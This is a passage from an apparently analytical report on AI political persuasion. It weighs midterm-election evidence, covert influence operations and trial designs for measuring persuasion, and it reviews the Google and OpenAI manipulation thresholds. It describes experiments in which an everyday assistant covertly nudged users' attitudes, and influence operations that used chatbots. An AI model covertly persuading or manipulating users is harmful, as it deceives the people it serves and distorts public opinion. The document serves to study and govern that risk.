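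The effect might also accumulate beyond eight weeks, but fading would limit how much. In the social media pilot, about 16% of the effect remained after nine weeks. If every eight weeks of stealth persuasion added 0.034 SD and 16% of the total carried over each time, the effect would level off at about 0.04 SD (0.034 ÷ (1 − 0.16)), however long the company continued. The pilot's margin of error is consistent with a carry-over of up to about 64%, which would raise the limit to 0.09 SD, a quarter of the immediate effect of one open conversation.

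## The record of elections and influence operations

Velez and colleagues could detect a shift of 0.034 SD because they had a control group. A national election has none, so nobody can observe how the same electorate would have voted without AI.

Observation can establish how much persuasion people attempted and how many people responded to it. It can also rule out very large effects, which would be hard to miss. It is much worse at detecting small effects, because the economy, the candidates and the president's popularity also change how people vote.

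The US midterm elections of November 2026 are the most useful recent case. They were the first US national elections since AI beat expert persuaders in experiments, and campaigns used AI openly.

### Spending on AI advertisements

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, kept a list of advertisements that campaigns had generated or enhanced with AI. In May 2026 the list had 33 advertisements, with total spending of about $20 million. By early September it had 164, with spending just under $80 million, according to the project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reports that total spending had reached $137 million by mid-October, and the last published figure was $187 million.

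These totals are undercounts. The researchers found advertisements through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own viewing. No federal rule requires a disclaimer, and 78% of the spending they had identified by September went on advertisements without one. They will miss more AI video as it improves.

The totals are also a poor measure of the price of AI, because they are estimates of what campaigns paid to show the advertisements. A campaign that spent $500,000 on airtime for an AI video might have spent the same on airtime for a filmed one. The $187 million therefore doesn't show that AI led anyone to advertise more.

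Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 election cycle. This implies a 2024 total of about $60,000, less than the cost of a modest television campaign. The ratio therefore mostly reflects how few people were making such ads in 2024, or how few were identifying them.

In September, Republican candidates and their supporting groups accounted for 83% of the spending and the Democratic side for 14%, a slightly wider gap than in May. By the end the Republican share was about 90%, though Deck gives this as a share of advertisements and Tadepalli as a share of spending. The imbalance was partly the Democrats' choice. They were shunning AI advertisements and using the Republican ones as evidence that Republicans could not be trusted, according to a Washington Post report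 quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026).

### How campaigns judged the advertisements

Tadepalli writes that campaigns acknowledged the advertisements had not been very effective. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that, after heavy losses, Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try. James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents most often imitated in deepfakes (realistic fake videos of a real person), won the Senate race in Texas.

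These judgments are weak evidence about persuasion because strategists don't know what the result would have been with different advertisements. Talarico's winning margin might have been larger or smaller without the deepfakes.

The advertisements may even have lost votes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* argues that they can backfire, and cites a May 2026 survey in which 35% of registered voters called AI mostly bad and 16% mostly good. But a low opinion of AI need not make a particular message less persuasive. In the labelling experiment that Hedrih describes, policy messages worked equally well whether or not people were told AI had written them. A fake video of an opponent could still annoy people in ways that a written argument does not.

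### Conversations by text message

AI text messaging is closer to what the experiments tested, because the software can answer the voter. Usually a human writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. CBS News describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for the House in West Virginia, whose campaign had chatbots text voters even though he is "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to restrict new data centers.

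According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, out of every 100,000 voters targeted, 1,700 would reply and 170 to 340 would stay engaged that long. If support rose by 10 percentage points among everyone who replied, the campaign would gain 170 supporters, or 0.17 percentage points among the voters it targeted. If support rose by the same amount only among those who stayed engaged for an hour or more, the campaign would gain 17 to 34 supporters.

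Companies that sell the technology report higher reply rates. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5–10% of people respond, and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But Santalucia also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. The two rates are compatible if most replies don't lead to a conversation (many are presumably requests to stop), or if the company texted the same people repeatedly.

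One conversation per hundred texts is close to what Chen and colleagues got from Meta, where fewer than one in a hundred people who saw their paid invitation had a real conversation. The price per conversation may also be similar, which would mean that texting has not yet made it much cheaper to get people's attention. At an illustrative three cents a text, each of Vector Political's conversations would cost between $2.50 and $3.75 before the cost of running the model, which is about what Chen and colleagues paid.

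The short format of text messages also removes some of the AI's advantage. Tom Carroll, the head of the texting company Convos, told NPR that its bots say a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question because, he said, the era of long political texts is over. In the expert comparison, AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to keep to human length and speed.

Voters may also give political messages less attention as campaigns send more of them, and better replies from an AI can't persuade people who never read the first message. Jessica Alter, who chairs a nonprofit that helps Democrats with technology, said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. One voter in Cleveland described getting up to five political texts a day.

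### How often people ask chatbots about voting

People also asked chatbots political questions on their own initiative. A Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them. McQue also reports that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates, so they could influence votes without anyone intending it.

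The best usage data come from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The company analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day.

| Share of US Claude.ai conversations | One week before October 14 | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, broadly defined | 5.75% | about 10% |
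| Elections or voting | 0.51% | more than 5% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | not published |

The share concerning elections rose about tenfold within weeks. The timing matters because an opinion that changes on Election Day has almost no time to change back. If a chatbot's answers lean one way, most of their effect on the vote probably comes from the last few days, and a yearly average would hide it.

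The share of conversations also understates the share of users involved. If a typical user had ten conversations in the October week, 0.51% of conversations could come from up to about 5% of users. By the same reasoning, requests for a voting recommendation could come from one user in a thousand.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses other Anthropic data, from April and May 2026, and puts politics at about 0.5% of US conversations, similar to the share for home furnishing. This is far below the October figure of 5.75%, but the categories differ. In the April and May data, each conversation is assigned to one main topic, while the October figure includes any conversation that touches on public policy or social issues.

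The two analyses' figures for advice are closer. In the spring data, about 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. That is 0.015% of all conversations, close to the 0.01% that Anthropic found in October. Nearly half of the political conversations ended in an explanation.

The same study used states with later primary elections as a control group. Eight states with enough data held primaries in May, and 22 others voted later. Political conversations rose from about 0.4% to 0.5% of the total in the early states and hardly changed in the others, so the primaries probably caused the rise. This comparison can't show whether the chatbots' answers changed any votes.

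Growth since the last presidential election is harder to judge. In 2024, elections accounted for less than 0.5% of activity across Anthropic's products, and just over 1% in the weeks before the vote, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*. Anthropic reported that users asked for explanation or analysis in about two-thirds of election-related conversations during election week. Elections' share of use was therefore no higher in October 2026 than in the run-up to the 2024 vote, although midterms attract less interest and the 2024 figures include business products. But more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier US election, so the same share represents many more conversations.

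Most people wanted facts, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. Voters have little other information about these contests, so the answers may matter more there. However, Claude's users are not representative of voters, and people may ask other chatbots for different things.

### The argument from missing evidence

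Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to persuasion technology better than any human, its effects should be visible, and they aren't. In an election, Tadepalli expects AI persuasion to produce a late swing towards the side that used it, which the final polls would partly miss. Republicans did most of the spending on AI advertisements, so by this argument they should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

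Comparing election results with polls is a better way to judge advertising than looking at results alone. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so Republican losses by themselves don't show whether advertising had an effect. A poll taken just before the election already reflects most of the national mood, so the difference between the poll and the result should include the effect of anything that changed voters' minds in the last few days.

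It also includes polling errors. In 2020, before any campaign had a capable chatbot, American polls underestimated Republicans, missing by a similar amount in the opposite direction. These errors tend to go in the same direction across many races because pollsters make similar assumptions about who will vote and fail to reach the same kinds of people, so averaging over more races removes little of the error.

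Much of the advertising also ran too early for this test to detect its effect. The Wesleyan Media Project had identified $137 million of the $187 million, almost three-quarters, by mid-October. The final polls would have counted anyone those advertisements persuaded as a Republican voter, so the result would have matched the polls. Only the remaining quarter could have produced the swing that Tadepalli was looking for.

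Even very successful AI advertisements would have had no detectable effect here. Coppock and colleagues estimate that an advertisement raises a candidate's vote by 0.7 percentage points among people who see it. That estimate is uncertain, but suppose that AI doubled the effect, that half of voters in a key race saw the advertisements and that none of the effect faded. AI would then have added 0.35 percentage points to the candidate's vote, or 0.7 points to the margin if every added vote came from the opponent. Republicans would have trailed their polls by four points instead of 4.7.

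A backlash is another possible explanation. The advertisements could have persuaded some people and still had a zero or negative net effect if they repelled as many voters as they attracted, or if the Democrats' attacks on them worked. That would limit AI persuasion, but the limit would come from voters' attitudes to AI-made campaigning, and we would learn little from it about how well a model argues.

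The largest gap in the argument is that the advertisements were not conversations. In the experiments where AI beat human experts, it could respond to what each person wrote. In an advertisement, AI may only have supplied the pictures for a script that a person wrote. The midterms were therefore mainly a test of cheaper video production. Texting did involve conversation, but it reached too few people to affect the national result.

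Tadepalli's conclusion is better supported as a claim about reach. If conversations with AI had already changed the minds of a tenth of the electorate, campaigns would know whom they had talked to. Reply rates of 1.7% rule out persuasion on that scale by text. The results of the eight-week stealth experiment also suggest that reach is a limit.

### Covert influence operations

Governments and companies that run fake accounts risk no backlash for using AI if nobody knows they are using it, and they can lie more freely than political campaigns. If AI had made covert persuasion much more effective, they might be the first to benefit.

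Researchers often rate such operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. It measures how far an operation's material has spread, in six categories:

| Category | How far the material has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on each of several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
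| 4 | Beyond social media, into mainstream news |
| 5 | Repeated by celebrities or other prominent people |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on influence operations that used ChatGPT from countries including Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report rated above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence operations from 1 to 6. Many of them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

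This is good evidence that access to a language model did not by itself give those operations an audience, but weaker evidence about operations in general. Even if the five were a random sample, finding no success among them would be compatible with a success rate as high as 45%. They were not, because OpenAI could report only operations it had detected, and clumsy ones are easier to detect. The report dates from 2024, so it cannot show what an operation could do with the models of 2026.

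More recent figures from developers count attempts at misuse. Requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002% of US conversations in the October sample, and the company says misuse remained rare through the election. In a sample of 250,000, that is about five conversations, so the true rate could easily be half or double. Even a large operation could account for few conversations, because one conversation can produce hundreds of posts. A government that wants to avoid detection can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no developer will count its requests.

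### More output without more influence

The number of accounts or posts is the easiest thing to count, and AI increases it directly. Influence depends on how many real people read the posts and what the posts do to them. An invented example shows how far these can diverge:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Real readers per post | 20 | 3 |
| Total readings | 2,000 | 3,000 |
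| People persuaded, at 1 per 1,000 readings | 2 | 3 |

The operation's output rises tenfold, but its influence rises by only 50%, because the accounts have mostly the same followers as before and those followers don't read ten times as much. The operation stays in the same category on the Breakout Scale. Counting only posts would make the threat appear to have grown tenfold.

The Midas Project, an organisation that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts that argued against export controls and for letting Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that any of them changed a reader's mind. A single anonymous post seems unlikely to have done so, but this is a guess because nobody measured readers' opinions. The accounts might also have been meant to change which views people think are normal. Models of coordinated accounts suggest that many apparent supporters can do this even if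 each post is unconvincing.

The Breakout Scale would not detect this either, because it rates how far an operation spreads, not whether people believe it. An operation that converted every member of one small forum would remain in category 1, while a story that nobody believed could reach category 4 if a newspaper repeated it. The steps between categories are also uneven. A single journalist's decision can move an operation from category 2 to category 4 overnight, so a sudden rise in the ratings would not necessarily mean that AI had crossed a threshold in persuasive ability.

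### Hidden success and early adoption

The obvious reply to Tadepalli is that the most successful covert persuasion leaves no evidence. People persuaded by an anonymous account will usually remember the argument but not the account, and nobody will report an operation that looks like ordinary opinion.

How far this weakens the argument depends on the size of the effect. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI persuasion already has a very large effect, and that such an effect would have a 90% chance of leaving clear traces. If a small effect would have only a 5% chance of leaving them, then finding none should lower that 20% to about 3%. But finding none barely changes the odds between a small effect and no effect, because neither is likely to leave clear traces.

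Secret influence operations could have had small effects that went undetected, but large effects would be hard to hide. An operation that moved millions of votes would need millions of people to read its material, and some of them would notice the accounts, save the posts or complain. Platforms and researchers look for these signs. An operation aimed at a few hundred officials or the members of one party branch is much easier to hide.

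The other reply is that campaigns have only just started using AI. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026, and had reached roughly half that number by the summer. Companies told NPR that their clients prefer not to talk about using AI, so adoption may be wider than it looks. But if 50 companies had each held 30,000 conversations, each with the laboratory effect of 10 percentage points, they would have changed only 150,000 minds in an electorate of more than 100 million.

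Total persuasion is small now because adoption is at an early stage, but that doesn't mean it will become large. Texting could make it large only if reply rates didn't fall as more campaigns sent more texts, and the history of political texting suggests they would. Chatbots that people already consult don't depend on reply rates, because their users start the conversation. If total persuasion does grow quickly, the Election Day figures suggest that the growth is more likely to come from these chatbots than from texting.

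### The size of effect each source could reveal

A large enough effect would have shown up in each of these sources, although none of them measures opinion before and after contact with AI. The polling figure below is based on the assumption that polls typically miss the margin by three or four points, so an effect would have to be about twice that size to stand out.

| Source | What it counts | What would have stood out |
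|---|---|---|
| Results compared with final polls | Late changes in races with good polling | A shift of 6–8 points in the margin |
| Totals for AI advertisements | Spending on those that researchers identified | A change in spending, but no effect on opinion |
| Replies to AI texts | Voters who answer | Widespread contact, but no effect on opinion |
| Anthropic's usage samples | Topics of conversations | A change of about 0.04 percentage points in the share about elections |
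| Breakout Scale ratings | How far detected operations spread | Material that reached several communities or the news |

A shift of 6 to 8 points in the margin means that 3 or 4 voters in every 100 switched sides. If each conversation had an effect of 10 percentage points, AI would have had to talk to 30% to 40% of the electorate shortly before the vote to produce that shift, and no campaign came close to that.

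The illustrative campaign at the start, which moved opinion by 0.075 percentage points, would have changed the margin by 0.15 points. Polls would have to be at least 40 times more accurate to detect that change. Usage data are precise enough to show small changes in the topics people ask about, but a chatbot could start favouring one party in every answer without changing those topics.

Influence on the result is hardest to detect in small contests. Few pollsters survey judicial races or local ballot measures, so there is usually no forecast to compare the result with. These are also the contests in which people most often asked Claude to help them choose.

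## Measurements that could separate a small lasting effect from an early large one

Election results are too noisy to show whether a small effect is growing, so the evidence will have to come from experiments and usage data. But over the range researchers have measured, an effect that will stay small can look the same as the start of a large one.

### Curves that agree at low doses

In the stealth experiment, people in the stealth group had about one persuasive conversation each in eight weeks, and their attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations (SD) (standard error 0.018 SD). The table gives five invented curves, all of which fall within the experiment's 95% interval (0 to 0.07 SD) at one or two conversations. The S-shaped curves follow the formula Cx² ÷ (x² + 70C), where x is the number of conversations and C is the ceiling.

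| Curve | 1 conversation (SD) | 2 conversations (SD) | 6 conversations (SD) | 20 conversations (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| S-shaped, ceiling 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| S-shaped, ceiling 0.5 | 0.014 | 0.051 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| S-shaped, ceiling 1.0 | 0.014 | 0.054 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

The curves differ by at most 0.012 SD at one or two conversations, but at 20 conversations the highest prediction is more than six times the lowest.

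The early part of an S-shaped curve contains almost no information about its ceiling. With two conversations per person, a trial would need about 70,000 people to distinguish a ceiling of 0.2 from one of 1.0, even if the researchers already knew the rest of the formula. With 20 conversations per person, a trial the size of the stealth experiment could do it easily. Increasing each person's exposure would therefore help far more than recruiting more people.

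The same problem affects forecasts of capability. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a flexible curve predicted persuasiveness no better than a logarithmic one, but their data covered only models that existed in 2025.

### Repeating one experiment on every model

A standing experiment would test each new model on the same issues, with the same questions and the same kind of participants. Every round should also include an old model, because participants and public debate change. Grok 4's measured effect fell between two rounds of tests in 2025, although the model was the same. An open-weight model would be the best choice for this, since its developer cannot withdraw or update it. Each model should get several fixed prompts, because a prompt that suits one generation can limit the performance of the next.

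Equal gains from one generation to the next would suggest steady growth, and shrinking gains would suggest an approaching ceiling. Growing gains are what the lower part of an S-shaped curve would produce. To measure them, researchers can compare the latest gain with the one before:

**acceleration = (third effect − second effect) − (second effect − first effect)**

Estimates of the acceleration are noisy. In the 2025 tests, the standard error on each model's effect was around 1.2 percentage points. With three evenly spaced generations, the standard error on the acceleration would be 2.9 points, so the experiment could reliably detect only an acceleration of at least about 8 points per generation. Testing five generations, with the same number of people per model, would reduce the standard error to 0.64 points and the smallest detectable acceleration to 1.8 points. Those five generations would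 span two years if a new one came out every six months.

A sudden jump is easier to find, because a single comparison of two models in the same round would reveal a difference of about 5 points. That comparison would not show whether the more persuasive model had crossed a general threshold or its developer had changed the post-training, so researchers would also need to check whether other companies' models jumped at a similar level of capability.

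### Several doses over months

Velez and colleagues did not assign people to different amounts of exposure. A new trial could do so by varying how many times the assistant tries to persuade each person, or by inviting people to different numbers of openly persuasive conversations.

Suppose one group gets the dose from the stealth experiment and another gets twice as much, which doubles the effect from 0.034 to 0.068 SD. The trial has to detect a gap of 0.034 SD. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the gap is real. That requires the gap to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the figures from the stealth experiment give:

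**people needed = 2,566 × (2.8 × 0.018 ÷ 0.034)² ≈ 5,600**

81% of participants answered the final survey, so the trial would have to start with about 7,000. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters to get 3,160 participants. At the same rate, recruiting 7,000 would require 11 million invitations, nearly as many as the 12.1 million usable email addresses in the three states' voter files. Each person could earn up to $42 for eight weeks of use and the final survey, so payments could total about $290,000.

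A test for curvature needs at least three equally spaced doses, because a larger effect at a higher dose doesn't reveal the shape of the curve. The test adds the effects of the lowest and highest doses and subtracts twice the effect of the middle one. The result is zero for a straight line, positive if the effect accelerates and negative if returns diminish.

Doubling the middle group's average quadruples its variance. With equal groups, the variances add up to 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, compared with 2 for a comparison of two groups. Detecting a curvature of 0.034 SD therefore takes three times as many people in each group. There are also three groups instead of two, so the total rises from 5,600 to about 25,000.

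Acceleration would be much easier to detect than diminishing returns. Suppose the lowest dose has an effect of 0.034 SD and the other groups get two and three times that dose. If the effect grows with the square of the dose, the curvature is 0.068 SD, and a trial needs about 6,300 people to detect it. If each doubling of the dose adds 0.034 SD, as with logarithmic returns, the curvature is only −0.014 SD, and the trial needs almost 150,000 people.

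Researchers can avoid such numbers by spreading the doses more widely. Four groups of about 1,300 people could have 0, 2, 6 or 20 persuasive conversations per person. The study would need only about 5,100 people, and each effect would have a standard error of about 0.018 SD, as in the stealth experiment. The six-conversation group matters because some curves cross. The straight line and the S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 0.5 are 0.10 SD apart at six conversations, but only 0.04 SD apart at 20.

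Delivering 20 covert arguments would be difficult because participants in the stealth experiment had only about 18 suitable openings each in eight weeks. The trial would have to last longer or use open persuasion. Participants given a high dose would also be more likely to notice the persuasion, but so would the users of any company that tried to persuade them this often.

A longer trial would also help show whether small effects last. If every eight weeks of stealth persuasion added 0.034 SD and none of it faded, the total would reach 0.22 SD after a year. If the effect faded as fast as in the social media pilot, the total would level off at 0.04 SD. A single follow-up eight weeks after a short trial would need about 8,000 people to distinguish these cases. A year-long trial the size of the original could distinguish them easily, since the two totals would differ by ten times the standard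 error.

Researchers would need to end every group's exposure on the same day and keep surveying people afterwards. Otherwise, the high-dose group might show a larger effect only because its members had heard the argument more recently. Velez and colleagues cancelled their follow-up, so nobody knows whether the effect they found lasted.

### Randomising whole communities

If people who change their minds go on to persuade others, a trial that randomises individuals can miss that further persuasion. It may also underestimate the direct effect, because some of the control group will hear the argument from people in the treatment group.

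Researchers could instead randomise towns, workplaces or online forums. In some communities, half the members would have a persuasive conversation with an AI, and in others nobody would. Researchers would then compare people who had no conversation in the communities where half did with people in the communities where nobody did. If their opinions differ, the persuasion has spread.

An open conversation, with its effect of 0.36 SD, would suit this trial better than a stealthy one. If half of a community has an open conversation, the average member moves by 0.18 SD. If R, the number of further people each convert persuades, is 0.5 and the influence spreads evenly, people who had no conversation also move by 0.18 SD. If R is 0.1, they move by 0.02 SD.

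People in the same community tend to think alike, so surveying neighbours gives less information than surveying the same number of strangers. The standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people surveyed per community and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With 50 people per community and a correlation of 0.02, the required sample roughly doubles. Detecting an effect of 0.18 SD would take about 400 people in eight communities, though a real trial should have a few dozen communities, because with only eight the groups being compared could easily differ by chance. Detecting an effect of 0.02 SD would take about 32,000 people in 650 communities.

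Such a trial can therefore detect strong feedback but is unlikely to measure weak feedback. This matters little for forecasting, because feedback as weak as R = 0.1 adds only 11% to the total effect.

Varying the share of members who have a conversation would test for a tipping point. With simple contagion, the other members should move roughly in proportion to that share, whereas with a tipping point they should hardly move when 10% of members have a conversation but move sharply at some higher share.

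When a company plans to give a feature to everybody, researchers can randomise the order in which communities receive it. Communities still waiting serve as controls for those that already have the feature. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, among others. Its review of existing trials records whether researchers accounted for effects that change with the length of exposure. Accounting for these changes is essential in a stepped-wedge trial because the first communities have had the feature longest, and a single average over all communities could hide a growing effect.

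These trials also raise an ethical problem, because they could influence people who never agreed to take part. Open persuasion on a low-stakes subject would be easier to justify than a simulated covert campaign.

### Letting both sides use AI

Nearly all the experiments so far have given participants one persuader, while the contest models describe two. A trial could assign people to hear from an AI on one side, an AI on the other, both or neither.

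A test of how opposing persuaders interact should use models of unequal strength, because the effects of equally persuasive ones could cancel out in many different ways. Suppose a strong model moves opinion by 14 points on its own and a weaker one moves it by 8 in the other direction. If the effects simply subtract, people who hear both should move 6 points towards the stronger model's side. A smaller shift would mean that opposition reduces the advantage of a better model. A larger shift would mean that the stronger model also undermines the weaker one's arguments, in which case unequal access to AI would matter more than one-sided experiments imply. Testing for a departure from 6 points in either direction requires about twice as many people per group as comparing two groups.

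The total number of conversations should vary too. Some participants could have three conversations with one side and two with the other, while others have six and four. If the result depends on the ratio between the two numbers, doubling both should change little. If it depends on the difference, doubling both should give the side with more conversations a larger lead.

### Measuring reach in ordinary use

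Reach is much easier to measure than small changes in opinion. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, describes a representative survey of 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election. It found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used chatbots to look for information relevant to their vote. The margin of error on the 13% is about 1.3 points, so repeating the survey at each election would easily reveal a doubling of that share.

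For a rough upper bound, suppose all of those voters had a persuasive conversation with an effect of 10 percentage points, all the chatbots leaned the same way, and 15% of the effect lasted. The total shift would be 0.13 × 10 × 0.15, or about 0.2 percentage points. Most of those voters probably didn't have a persuasive conversation, so the true figure would be lower.

Chatbot companies can measure use more precisely from their own records. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, 1,501 of 202,521 conversations, or 0.74%, concerned the midterms. For such figures to be useful, companies would need to keep the categories the same from year to year. They would also need to count users, because a few people can account for many conversations.

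Measuring reach alone does not show what is in the chatbots' answers. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. If reach doubled while audits and experiments found no change in the answers or their effect on each person, the total effect should roughly double too. Growth in both reach and the effect per person would be a stronger warning than the same growth in only one of them.

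### Existing tracking projects

The AI Trials Observatory, by Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg, is a living review of randomised trials of how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. The first version came out in November 2026, and they intend to update it as new trials appear. Velez and colleagues cite its finding that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD across nine trials.

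Once the review includes enough trials, plotting their effects against the release dates of the models would give a rough version of the standing experiment. But the trials use different topics, participants and lengths of conversation, so a rising trend might come from better experiments rather than better models. Correcting false beliefs is also only one kind of persuasion, and it may not improve at the same rate as arguing for a policy.

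The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced systems over two years. According to a summary of its trends report by the trade association techUK, AI models become more persuasive with scale, and targeted post-training can make them more persuasive still. The levers study reached the same conclusions, but the institute's researchers helped write it, so the report should not count as independent confirmation.

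Kowal and colleagues come closer to repeating one test across releases. They measure whether models will attempt harmful persuasion, and have found large differences between versions. This tracking can quickly reveal when safeguards fail, but it doesn't measure whether the attempts persuade people.

### Forecasts that could turn out wrong

In 2023, Altman forecast "superhuman persuasion" without giving a date or a test. The forecast has already come true if it means changing more minds than elite debaters in a typed conversation, but nobody has shown that it has come true for changing how people vote or persuading them face to face.

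The levers study makes a more testable prediction, that ten times the compute adds about 1.6 points to the effect of a conversation. However, its estimate for commercial models alone was 0.3 points, with a wide margin of error, so a gain of either 0 or 2 points would be consistent with one of the two estimates. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarised issues but don't say how much smaller.

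A good question for a forecasting market would have to specify the participants, the measure, the size of the effect and the deadline. For example, will a preregistered trial with at least 5,000 participants find, by the end of 2028, that covert arguments from an everyday assistant shift attitudes by 0.1 SD or more, measured four weeks after the last argument? An effect of 0.1 SD would be about three times the one in the stealth experiment. The answer would also be no if nobody paid for the trial, so forecasters should separately estimate the chance that such a trial takes place.

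### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Developers have to decide whether to release models long before anyone can complete these tests. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that decisions about deployment and safety increasingly draw on human uplift studies, which measure how AI changes what people can do, usually through randomised trials. A company also needs a threshold for how large an effect is too large, because even a good trial does not determine that.

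In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this level but still labels it exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. The framework does not define "substantially" numerically.

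Google tests models against the critical level before their first external release. It also sets lower alert thresholds, meant to give warning before a model reaches that level. If a model passes an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the risk still seems acceptable and the model still seems far from the critical level, the response may include changing the alert threshold. A model that reaches the critical level needs safeguards and a written case that it is safe before external release.

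The case for this approach is that it requires someone to examine the evidence at a set point, even if the risk grows smoothly without a natural threshold. Google can also draw on experiments on people. Google DeepMind (2026) says its manipulation research helps track models against this level.

But those experiments may not be precise enough. Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro was too small to reliably detect even a fairly large improvement over the previous model. Without a numerical threshold, outsiders also cannot tell what result would have triggered a response. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a member of the research organisation GovAI, says that the framework relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

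The April 2026 version also added "tracked capability levels" for significant but less severe harm. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models' ability to evade oversight. Manipulation has no such level, although a level reached earlier would be especially useful for a risk that may grow gradually.

For manipulation, Google recommends only moderate security against model theft. It argues that this kind of harm develops more slowly than others and that society can defend itself. Google is in effect predicting that feedback will be weak or will reduce persuasion, which community trials could test. Google's framework also treats a release as less risky if other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for one company, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer could set the standard for all.

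A low threshold has the opposite weakness, because it can't warn of further growth once models have passed it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses a yellow line as an early warning that stronger safeguards are needed, and a red line for intolerable risk. In tests that ended in July 2025, most of the 18 models had already passed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and none had passed the red line.

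### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI also used to grade its models' persuasion risk, but in April 2025 it stopped specifically evaluating their persuasive abilities under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether models are safe to release. Its recent models had by then reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

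OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through measures including its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also left persuasion off its list of research categories, which covers possible severe risks that do not yet qualify for full tracking. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

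OpenAI has since partly reversed this. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. The framework sets graded tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It describes OpenAI's approach to manipulation as exploratory and favours monitoring after release over testing before it. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

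A good argument for monitoring users is that the harm from persuasion depends on reach, which a company can't observe before release. The stealth experiment also showed that a model can be very persuasive in a survey yet have little effect in everyday use. Monitoring lets a company look for real campaigns instead of guessing from laboratory results.

Monitoring works best against campaigns that look suspicious. It can miss a small bias spread over millions of ordinary answers, and it is a weak safeguard if the company itself wants to influence its users. One example of severe harm in OpenAI's framework is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A gradual change in public opinion doesn't fit that description well. Once a company stops testing persuasion before release, it has no baseline for judging whether the next model is more persuasive.

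Testing and monitoring also measure different parts of the same total. If a new model is 50% more persuasive per conversation and twice as many people discuss politics with it, the total effect triples, even though neither change alone might be large enough to trigger a response. A threshold for the two multiplied together would catch this, but the company would have to keep measuring both.
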